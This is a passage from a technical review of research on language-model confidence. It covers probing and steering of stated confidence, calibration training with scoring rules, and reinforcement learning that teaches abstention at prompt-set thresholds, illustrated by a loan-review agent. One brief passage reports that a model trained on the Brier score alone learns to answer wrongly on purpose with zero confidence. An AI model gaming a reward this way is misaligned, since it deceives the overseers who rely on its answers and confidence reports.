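Stated confidence added information about what the model would do, and better knowledge of the answer doesn't explain this, because stated confidence was worse than the answer probability at detecting errors. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the answer probability was higher for the right one 63% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Stated confidence was higher for the right one only 53% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

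*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed this up with eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence without knowing that a choice would follow. It then saw its answer again and either committed to it or replaced it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 16 percentage points on the same kind of pairwise comparison. The answer probability predicted both about equally well.

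Some of that gap could arise simply because a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off. Its confidence would then predict abstention better than correctness, even if the model reported it honestly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probability could explain. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder still predicted whether the model abstained (a median of 64% on the pairwise comparison) but not whether its answer was correct (49%).

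Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer. But mistaken doubt could produce the same pattern. A model that wrongly doubts a correct answer will give it low confidence and withhold it, and such doubts needn't be related to correctness. On either reading, the stated confidence and the decision whether to answer come from the same source.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with a pairwise score of 94%, compared with 66% for correctness. Kumaran also built a steering vector from activations at this point, which avoids the weakness of the earlier vector. This vector contrasts answers with high and low stated confidence, and removes whatever that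 contrast shares with the answer probability. Steering toward low confidence raised abstention more than steering toward high confidence lowered it, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained only about 15% of the time to begin with. Kumaran claims only that the stated confidence and the later decision reflect a shared internal state, not that the first causes the second.

### Where the number comes from

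A model could compute its confidence only when asked for it, or it could compute it as it finishes the answer and report it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. It compared activations at the line break right after the answer with those at the colon right before the confidence rating. Activations at the line break cannot reflect a request for a rating that comes later.

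Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also changed it, but most strongly in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the next token (a word or piece of a word) after the line break had no effect. The researchers then copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same.

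Blocking the flow of information between positions helped trace the route. Blocking the direct flow from the question and answer to the colon changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the flow from the line break to the colon changed up to 21%, but only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, this block had no effect beyond the control, possibly because the information travelled through the extra text in between. The effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues regard the stored value as the main source of the rating but not the only one.

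The stored value reflects more than the probability of the answer's words. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the position that generates the answer had no effect on the rating. The signal also seems to serve other purposes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found that it predicts better than stated confidence alone whether a model will notice an error, and also predicts which errors the model can fix.

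If this account is right, the 0.6 on the loan file reports a value that the agent had already stored. Changing the 0.6 to 0.95 would leave the stored value unchanged, and the agent would have two conflicting signals to act on.

A model's stated confidence can also be changed without changing what the model knows. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict how often a model gets a question right and another to predict the confidence it states. In Qwen2.5 7B, the two probes' directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (0 means perpendicular). Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a stated-confidence direction moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for wording. Strengthening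 20 internal features linked to uncertainty made Qwen3-4B's replies sound less certain.

Miao and Ungar then set the steering strength separately for each question so that the rating matched the accuracy the first probe predicted. For Mistral 7B, this cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points. They steered the model only while it rated itself, and it solved the problems in a separate, unsteered pass, so its problem-solving did not change. An agent corrected this way would give its supervisor more accurate confidence ratings but could keep making the same decisions. The models in this study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the two directions may be more closely linked in larger models.

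### Inserting a sentence into the reasoning

The experiments so far changed activations, but Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, changed the text, which is closer to editing the stated number. They let a model reason about a question and, just before the reasoning ended, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could then reason further before answering or calling a search or retrieval tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in tool use came from that sentence.

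The experiment used nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families and two sets of multi-step questions. Adding a sentence of doubt to a model's reasoning led to more tool calls than adding a sentence of confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. The difference ranged from 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B to 66.5 for the much smaller Gemma 4 E4B, both on the same question set. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, it was between 53 and 70 points. Interrupting and restarting the reasoning without adding a sentence changed almost nothing. Adding a neutral sentence usually had little effect either, although it cut Qwen3-32B's tool use by 31 points on one question set.

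Saxena and Upadhyay also checked whether the inserted sentence changed the right decisions. They counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to the tool on a question it had failed without help, or to answering on one it had solved. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only 2 points better than changing the same number of decisions at random. Without any inserted sentence, the models showed some knowledge of which questions they would fail, calling the tool slightly more often on those questions, by a median of 5.6 points, but the changes barely reflected that knowledge.

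A model can score poorly on targeting even when its stated confidence governs its actions. The researchers inserted each sentence whether or not it was true, so, as they point out, a model that always obeyed it would score no better than random. A supervisor who wants the agent to follow its stated confidence would want that obedience, but it is only as useful as the confidence is accurate. Most of the open-weight models followed the sentence some of the time, and when they overrode it, the override seldom reflected better knowledge of their own ability.

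Okcu and colleagues found that inserted text had even stronger effects on gpt-oss-20b in their grid world. They cut the model's reasoning short, added a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct, and made it move immediately. If the model had been giving its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. At 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

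They also paired the description of one situation with reasoning from another in which the model had made a different move. The model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move in the described situation only 0.13 to 0.17.

Changing activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, from which they could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal size. Replacing the entire internal state of those tokens at one layer with the state from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers caution that other edits might work better.

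Differences between the tasks may explain this contrast with the steering results in Gemma. Gemma had to reply with a single digit, without written reasoning, so its activations at one position carried most of what determined the choice. gpt-oss-20b wrote out long reasoning and could refer back to it, so an edit to a few tokens left most of the relevant material in place. A confidence written early in a long piece of reasoning therefore has a better chance of affecting the action than one attached to a short answer. But the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so a number written at the end would usually describe a choice the model had already made.

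Neither text experiment edited a number. "I do not feel confident" is a clear hint to seek help, and a sentence naming the correct move is close to an instruction. But a number such as "Confidence: 0.6" implies an action only when the model compares it with a threshold.

### Sensitivity to confidence and obedience to a threshold

The equation fitted in the fourth phase shows how these results can hold alongside the seemingly conflicting result of RiskEval, in which abstention barely changed as the penalty for an error rose a thousandfold. A model is sensitive to its confidence if c is well above zero. To follow a threshold, it also needs b well above zero, a ratio c/b close to 1 and no strong bias from a. If c is large and b is near zero, the model abstains more on questions it is less confident about, but no more often when the penalty for an error rises. If a is also strongly negative,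 the model answers nearly everything, so even its sensitivity to confidence is hard to see.

Gemma 3 27B showed this combination. Steering changed its abstention rate by almost 60 points, yet the original threshold instruction had hardly any effect on it. Saxena and Upadhyay found a similar bias toward answering. When they offered models a free tool and told them it always returned a correct answer, the models still answered without it on 19% to 96% of the questions, depending on the model and the task.

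The two experiments also used different prompts and different measures of confidence. The threshold prompts in the four-phase experiment gave the required confidence as a percentage and presented abstention as asking a better-informed model for advice. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty and asked for a best answer. C in the fitted equation is the answer probability, while RiskEval compared choices with the written number. The correlation between these two measures was only 0.32 to 0.43 in the four models, so a model's choices could follow the answer probability fairly closely and still appear not to depend on the written number.

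For short answers, the best-supported explanation is that the stated number and the action both depend on a shared internal signal, and the model applies its own cut-off to that signal when it acts. Training that improves the signal could change which files the loan agent escalates, but the agent would still need to learn to move its cut-off when the lender changes the cost of an error.

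## What does reinforcement learning with scoring rules teach?

Training with scoring rules improves a model's stated confidence but does not train the model to act on it. In the main studies of the method, either outside software makes the decision or there is no decision to make. These studies provide good evidence about calibration, but very little about whether a calibrated model would hold back when its stated confidence is too low to justify acting.

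### Why the true probability is the best report

Let c be the stated confidence and p the true probability that the answer is right. The Brier score is the squared difference between c and the outcome, so lower is better. Its expected value is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on c, and the first is zero only when c equals p. The expected score is therefore best when the model states the true probability, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper. If the model has a 60% chance of being right on the loan file, stating 0.6 gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

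Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between c and the outcome, rather than the squared difference. With p = 0.6, the expected score would be 0.6(1 − c) + 0.4c = 0.6 − 0.2c, which is lowest at c = 1. A model trained on that rule would learn to claim certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The logarithmic score is another common proper rule. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence and higher scores are better. A wrong answer stated with complete certainty scores negative infinity, so developers usually clip c to keep it away from 0 and 1.

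### Adding a Brier term to the correctness reward

*Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced the best-known method of this kind, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its own uncertainty and finally states a confidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − c)², reward if wrong = −c².

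The expected reward is p² − (c − p)², so for any given answer, the best number to state is p. A model that states p gets p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, a model can get a perfect Brier score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with the Brier score alone in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

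Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares their trained model with the untrained model and with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The pairwise score is again the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

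| Test questions | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other question sets | Untrained | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| Six other question sets | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| Six other question sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

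RLCR barely reduced accuracy, and the model's stated confidence became close to calibrated on HotpotQA. A missing paragraph is a fairly visible reason for doubt, so this may have been easier to learn than doubt about a half-remembered fact. On the six unfamiliar question sets, the calibration error was 21 points, which is less than half that of ordinary training but still large. With an error that size, a lender using a threshold of 0.75 could be letting through files with little better than an even chance of being right.

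Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR's calibration error was 10 points on mathematics problems and 25 on other problems, compared with 26 and 49 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict when the ordinary model was right. On mathematics, the classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a pairwise score of 78% against RLCR's 67%. RLCR did better than the classifier on unfamiliar questions.

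Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. Preventing the RLCR model from doing this analysis raised its error from 3 to 9 points.

The researchers sampled several answers to a question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote. An outside program counted the votes, and the model never had to choose between answering and abstaining. The study therefore tested the stated confidence and one outside use of it, but not whether the model acts on it.

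### The reward as an average over decisions

RLCR's reward has an exact interpretation in terms of the decisions of an outside agent. The agent reads c and acts if it is at least a threshold t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Acting earns 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong, and abstaining earns 0. The expected payoff of acting is p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so t is the decision threshold in the sense used so far. These are the payoffs for a penalty of L = t/(1 − t), multiplied by 1 − t so that the highest thresholds don't dominate the average.

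The agent acts at every threshold from 0 up to c. Its average payoff over all thresholds is therefore

if right: ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) dt = c − c²/2,

if wrong: ∫₀ᶜ (−t) dt = −c²/2.

Doubling these gives 2c − c², which equals 1 − (1 − c)², and −c². That is the RLCR reward.

This also explains why the penalty for misstating p is the square of the error. If the true probability is 0.6 and the model states 0.9, the agent wrongly acts exactly when the threshold is between 0.6 and 0.9. Its loss grows from 0 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0.3 at 0.9, and averages 0.045 over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Twice that is 0.09, the difference between the Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.24 computed above.

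*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the reward for language models in this way, using a slightly different payoff scale, and shows that other distributions of thresholds give other proper scoring rules. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the underlying mathematics to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalized in 1989.

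Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much different stakes matter. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights each threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 0.95 counts about five times as much as one of 0.5. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that this emphasizes extreme cases. Neither weighting suits a lender whose threshold is always 0.75. The Brier score treats stating 0.7 when the true probability is 0.6 as just as bad as stating 0.8 when it is 0.7, but only the second error changes whether the agent escalates the file.

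At the other extreme, rewarding accuracy alone amounts to setting every threshold to zero, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. Tan and colleagues tested rewards ranging from that case to ones that, in the terms used here, put more weight on high thresholds. In three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, shifting weight toward high thresholds generally made the trained models less overconfident. The exception was one model on one set of mathematics problems, where many badly formatted replies distorted the measurements.

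Wu and colleagues compared the equal weighting with a version of the logarithmic weighting in Qwen3 4B, trained on mathematics. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, equal weighting gave the better pairwise score, 95.5% against 89.4%. Logarithmic weighting raised the ratio of right to wrong answers more when an outside rule withheld doubtful answers. The two runs used different training algorithms, so the weighting may not account for the whole difference.

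### The choice that the reward leaves out

The agent that always acts on its stated confidence exists only in the derivation. During RLCR training, the model always answers, and the reward does not depend on what it does after stating its confidence. Training therefore fits the stated confidence to an agent that would follow it perfectly, but the model itself may not follow it.

The reward even favours answering over abstaining. A grader that checks answers against a key marks "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that abstains and states a confidence of 0 earns 0. A model that answers and honestly states a confidence of p earns p² on average, which is more than 0 whenever p is above 0. If training treated escalation as a wrong answer, deciding the earlier loan file at a stated confidence of 0.6 would earn an expected reward of 0.36, and escalating it would earn 0. But with an error penalty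 of 3, deciding that file loses the lender 0.6 points on average. A model that maximised this reward would state its confidence honestly and still decide every file.

A different scoring rule wouldn't fix this. Tan and colleagues proved that if a smooth reward makes honest confidence and best effort both optimal, it is a weighted average over thresholds like the one above, apart from constants that include a possible fixed bonus for right answers. All such rewards can be read as rewarding an agent whose actions follow its stated confidence. To train the model's own choice, a developer has to make that choice part of the task and reward it.

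Wu and colleagues first put sampled thresholds in the prompt, but the model's rate of abstention barely responded to them. They then trained the model's stated confidence and had an outside rule abstain whenever it fell below the threshold. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the confidence trained with the equal weighting had a pairwise score of 90%, compared with 79% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 71% for GPT-5, a far larger model. With the threshold at 0.5, the rule passed a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78% of problems, compared with 39% after ordinary training. Accuracy without abstention was 39.5%, slightly above the 36.1% from ordinary training.

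These are large gains for a system that acts on the model's stated confidence. The software did the abstaining, although Wu and colleagues describe the results as adaptive abstention by the model. Their experiments show what a lender could gain by applying an external threshold to the model's confidence, but not whether the model would escalate the same files if given the choice.

If one internal signal produces both the model's stated confidence and its action, as the steering and probing experiments suggest for short answers, then training the stated confidence with scoring rules could sharpen that signal and improve the action too. The training could also change only the last step, in which the model turns the signal into a number. To tell which happens, a study would have to measure the model's own choices before and after training, and none of the studies in this section did.

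### Training only the number

RLCR trains answers and confidence together, but several variants train confidence separately, which makes it easier to avoid changing the answers. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) had Llama 3 8B answer first, treated the answer as fixed, and used reinforcement learning with a clipped logarithmic score to train only the confidence number that followed. On the trivia questions used for training, calibration error fell from 35 to 2 points and accuracy stayed at 63%. The improvement carried over to medical exam questions, where the error fell from 45 to 11 points, but not to common-sense questions, where it stayed near 29. The study did not test whether the model acted on its stated confidence.

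*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a scoring rule but without reinforcement learning. Just before a model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability to each possible value from 0 to 100. The researchers computed the Brier score for each value, averaged the scores weighted by those probabilities, and trained the model directly to lower the average. Training used 2,000 examples and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The mean calibration error over five question sets fell from 28 to 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 38 to 29 for Qwen2.5 7B.

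*ConfTuner* also tested ways of using the model's stated confidence. In one test, the researchers told the model to revise any answer with a confidence below 0.5. In another, they sent its least confident answers to the stronger GPT-4o, which resembles escalation. Selecting answers by the trained model's confidence gave better candidates than using the original model's, and improved final accuracy by up to 9.3%. Both tests used a fixed procedure to act on the confidence, so neither shows the model choosing to revise or ask for help.

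*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) keeps reinforcement learning for both reasoning and confidence but rewards them separately. Each reward applies only to its own part of the output, so the calibration reward does not act directly on the reasoning. The method does not add a decision for the model to make.

### Agents that use tools

Looking things up or running code gives an agent new reasons for confidence, which may be bad. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared Qwen2.5 3B in three conditions: without a tool, with a tool and only instructions for using it, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. They then averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three conditions, where a good agent would state low confidence.

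| Questions | Tool | No tool | Instructions only | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues suggest that a program can fail with an error message, which signals a problem to the agent, whereas a search nearly always returns some text, which the agent takes as support for its answer. The explanation is plausible, but the search tasks were all factual questions and the code tasks were all mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether the tool or the type of question caused the difference. Even the lowest confidence in the table, 0.859, is far too high for answers that were all wrong.

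Search did raise the agent's accuracy, from 15.5% to 43.1% on Natural Questions, a set of questions taken from real search queries. A loan agent that looks up an applicant's employer might likewise make better decisions overall but be harder to stop when it is wrong, because its stated confidence would be above the lender's threshold for more of its errors.

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with the RLCR reward and found that it often damaged accuracy. Under this reward, a right answer stated with a confidence of 0 earns exactly as much as a wrong one stated with a confidence of 0. An honest model earns p² on average, so raising its chance of success from 5% to 10% gains it only 0.0075. On hard questions, the reward gives the model little reason to try. Their alternative adds a margin:

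reward if right = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²), reward if wrong = −β₂c².

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, an honest model earns p + βp² on average, and the same improvement from 5% to 10% raises its average reward by more than 0.05. The two constants must be equal, because otherwise the model would earn more on average by stating a number other than p.

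The next table gives results on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that the agents had not trained on. The ordinary agents had trained with search but without any reward for calibration.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary training | RLCR reward | Reward with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 34.8% | 21.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Calibration error | 61 | 3 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 40.7% | 24.4% | 40.9% |
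| Qwen2.5 7B | Calibration error | 44 | 5 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 42.2% | 33.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Calibration error | 29 | 4 | 11 |

The plain RLCR reward lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set in the full experiment. With the margin, accuracy never fell more than 0.7 points below ordinary training. The plain reward's low calibration errors are less impressive than they look, because a model can easily state an accurate confidence for an answer that is probably wrong.

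The margin also helped an agent that ran code. Its calibration error fell from 15 to 6 points on MATH-500 and from 69 to 57 on the harder AIME 2024 problems, where its stated confidence would still be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

The agents in Xuan and colleagues' study stated their confidence with their final answer, after they had finished searching. The study recorded accuracy and several measures of confidence but no later actions, so it did not test whether an agent with low confidence would search again or decline to answer.

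### What trained confidence tracks

Calibration usually gets worse on questions unlike those used in training, and Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a likely reason. They trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, using a squared-error loss. They defined true accuracy on each question as the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. They also measured consistency, which is how much the model concentrated its probability on a single option, right or wrong.

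Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on new topics was 0.73. Trained confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy on familiar questions and with consistency on unfamiliar ones. For Qwen3.5 9B on arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties outside the training set, it was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

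When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also switched to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the trained confidence resembled consistency. Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learn a general ability to estimate how settled their own answer is, which appears early in training and works on any subject. They conclude that the models also learn something closer to a memory of which kinds of question they tend to get right, which helps only with similar questions.

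Consistency is often a fair guide to accuracy, since a model that has learned a subject well gives the same correct answer each time. But consistency is misleading when a model has firmly learned something false. The trained model's confidence was far too high on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option.

Unlike RLCR, this experiment used supervised training, took confidence from a linear probe instead of the model's written output, and allowed no reasoning. The training also left the adapted models unable to answer the questions, so the study did not test any action. But squared error gives the same incentive as the Brier score, and a written number trained on one domain could well depend on the same two signals. The earlier finding that stated confidence tracks a model's readiness to commit better than it tracks correctness also fits this account.

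For a lender, the dangerous mistake is one that the agent makes the same way every time. Suppose it misreads the income of self-employed applicants, and its training included few such files. It would reach the same wrong decision on each file with high stated confidence, so all of those decisions would pass an external confidence threshold. Training the agent to act on its stated confidence would not help either.

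## Can reinforcement learning make a model follow a threshold in its prompt?

Reinforcement learning can make a model follow a threshold in its prompt, at least for single questions. In October 2026 a team showed that one model could learn to abstain more often when its prompt set a higher confidence threshold. In earlier attempts, models had responded little or not at all. The team's method rewards the model's choice to answer or abstain, which RLCR and related methods leave out. But the model never states a confidence, so its choice follows the number in the prompt rather than one it has stated.

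### One penalty, one threshold

The simplest way to reward the choice is to fix the error penalty L throughout training, so each value of L trains one threshold, L/(1 + L).

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets L to 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5. On CRAG, a set of factual questions, training Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents reduced its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. When the reward treated abstentions as errors, the trained model almost never abstained and answered 39.5% of questions wrongly.

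In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a separate model for each of several penalties. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5 4B on the harder problems in the MATH collection.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
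| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

The prompts stated the penalty for errors, but it never varied within a training run, so using it could not improve a model's reward. Each model learned a single compromise between errors and abstentions. With a penalty of 10 points per error, the model trained with no penalty scores −0.20 per problem and the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores +0.39. With no penalty, they score 0.89 and 0.64, respectively. A lender whose bad loans became more expensive, for example, would need a different model. A high penalty can also cause too much abstention. On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every problem.

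When the penalty for errors was high, these specialists did better than RLCR with an external threshold. At a penalty of 10, the specialist answered 62.9% of the MATH problems correctly and 2.8% wrongly, while RLCR with the external threshold answered 42.7% correctly and 2.6% wrongly. When errors carried no penalty, the two methods did about equally well. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that a specialist can use all its capacity for one decision, whereas RLCR has to learn an accurate confidence for every possible threshold.

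### Varying the threshold during training

To train one model that works at every threshold, a developer can vary the penalty and state it in the prompt. Wu and colleagues called this explicit risk thresholding. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1, gave Qwen3 4B the instruction proposed by Kalai and colleagues, and deducted t/(1 − t) points for an error. The model barely responded to t. At t = 0, where it should always answer, it abstained too much and was often less accurate than a model trained the ordinary way. Wu and colleagues concluded that sampling thresholds makes the optimization too noisy for the model to learn a coherent strategy.

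Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with five penalties between 0 and 10. Their model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points between the separately trained specialists. They point out that a model can ignore the stated penalty and still do reasonably well, because on average it is then rewarded as if the penalty were fixed at the mean, here 3.6. A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

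Another possible explanation is that one model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty at once. The October 2026 paper attributes this view to Mohamadi and colleagues, although the revised version of their paper treats the single-model case as an open optimization problem.

### How the training algorithm erases the penalty

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame the algorithm instead. Wu and colleagues had used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a popular algorithm for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. For each question the model writes a group of responses, often eight. GRPO converts the reward R of each response into an advantage,

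advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong answers and half are abstentions. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a confidence target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
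|---|---|---|
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Reward for abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Group mean | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Advantages after subtracting the mean (wrong, abstain) | −0.5, +0.5 | −4.5, +4.5 |
| Advantages after also dividing (wrong, abstain) | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the ninefold difference in stakes that remains after subtracting the mean. The same happens in any group with exactly two different rewards. If a fraction f of the responses earns the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − f)/f) for those responses and −√(f/(1 − f)) for the rest. Because these advantages depend only on f, such a group pushes the model exactly as it would under the fixed penalty of Wei and colleagues, whatever target above zero the prompt states.

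A group in which every response earns the same reward gives the model no training signal. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference between targets. If a third of the responses fall into each category, abstaining has an advantage of 0 at a target of 0.5 and about +0.59 at 0.9, so the model learns to abstain more at the higher target. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't make Wu and colleagues' method work.

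*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same algebra for a different purpose, showing that the division cancels any multiplier shared by all responses to a prompt, while subtracting the mean leaves it in place. Dr. GRPO is an existing version of GRPO without the division, and *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the two. Dropping the division has risks, though. In *GDPO* (2026), models learning to call tools received separate rewards for correct calls and correct formatting, and without the division they never learned the format.

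### Keeping the penalty under control

Without the division, the size of the penalty becomes a problem. An error costs 9 points at a target of 0.9 and would cost 99 at 0.99, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training and make it unstable. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, where t is the target and b is a number they choose:

right answer = (1 − t)ᵇ, wrong answer = −t(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹, abstention = 0.

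For a model whose probability of being right is p, the expected reward of answering is

(1 − t)ᵇ⁻¹(p − t),

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. The choice of b changes how strongly each target influences training but leaves the threshold where it was. With b = 0 the rewards are the original ones. With b = 1 a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, so an error at a target of 0.9 costs 0.9 points instead of 9. The team raised b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the targets would differ sharply early on and the updates would be more stable later. They call the whole method RLEC.

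Qwen3 4B was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. Each prompt included a target confidence, which was 0 for a tenth of the examples and spread evenly between 0 and 0.9 for the rest. The model was instructed to assess its confidence honestly, to answer only if its confidence was at least the target, and otherwise to reply that it was not sure.

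Across eight sets of test questions, the abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target went from 0.1 to 0.9. Accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The results for models trained with ordinary rewards, with a fixed penalty, or with Wu and colleagues' method barely changed with the target.

The extra abstentions were selective, since wrong answers on AIME competition problems fell much faster than right ones as the target rose. The model also responded to targets spaced 0.01 apart, with some small reversals, and to targets up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. A 30-billion-parameter version trained with room for longer reasoning solved more AIME problems (39% instead of 27%) and abstained less on mathematics at a target of 0.9, as a model should if it compares the target with its own chance of success.

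It still missed many targets. Its average accuracy of 81% was 9 points below a target of 0.9, and some results were worse. On SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of questions about obscure facts, the 4B model's accuracy when answering was 38 points below the target on average. When questions are easy, a model can also meet its target without abstaining. For example, a model that is right 93% of the time when it answers every question meets every target up to 0.9.

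### RLEC against an external threshold

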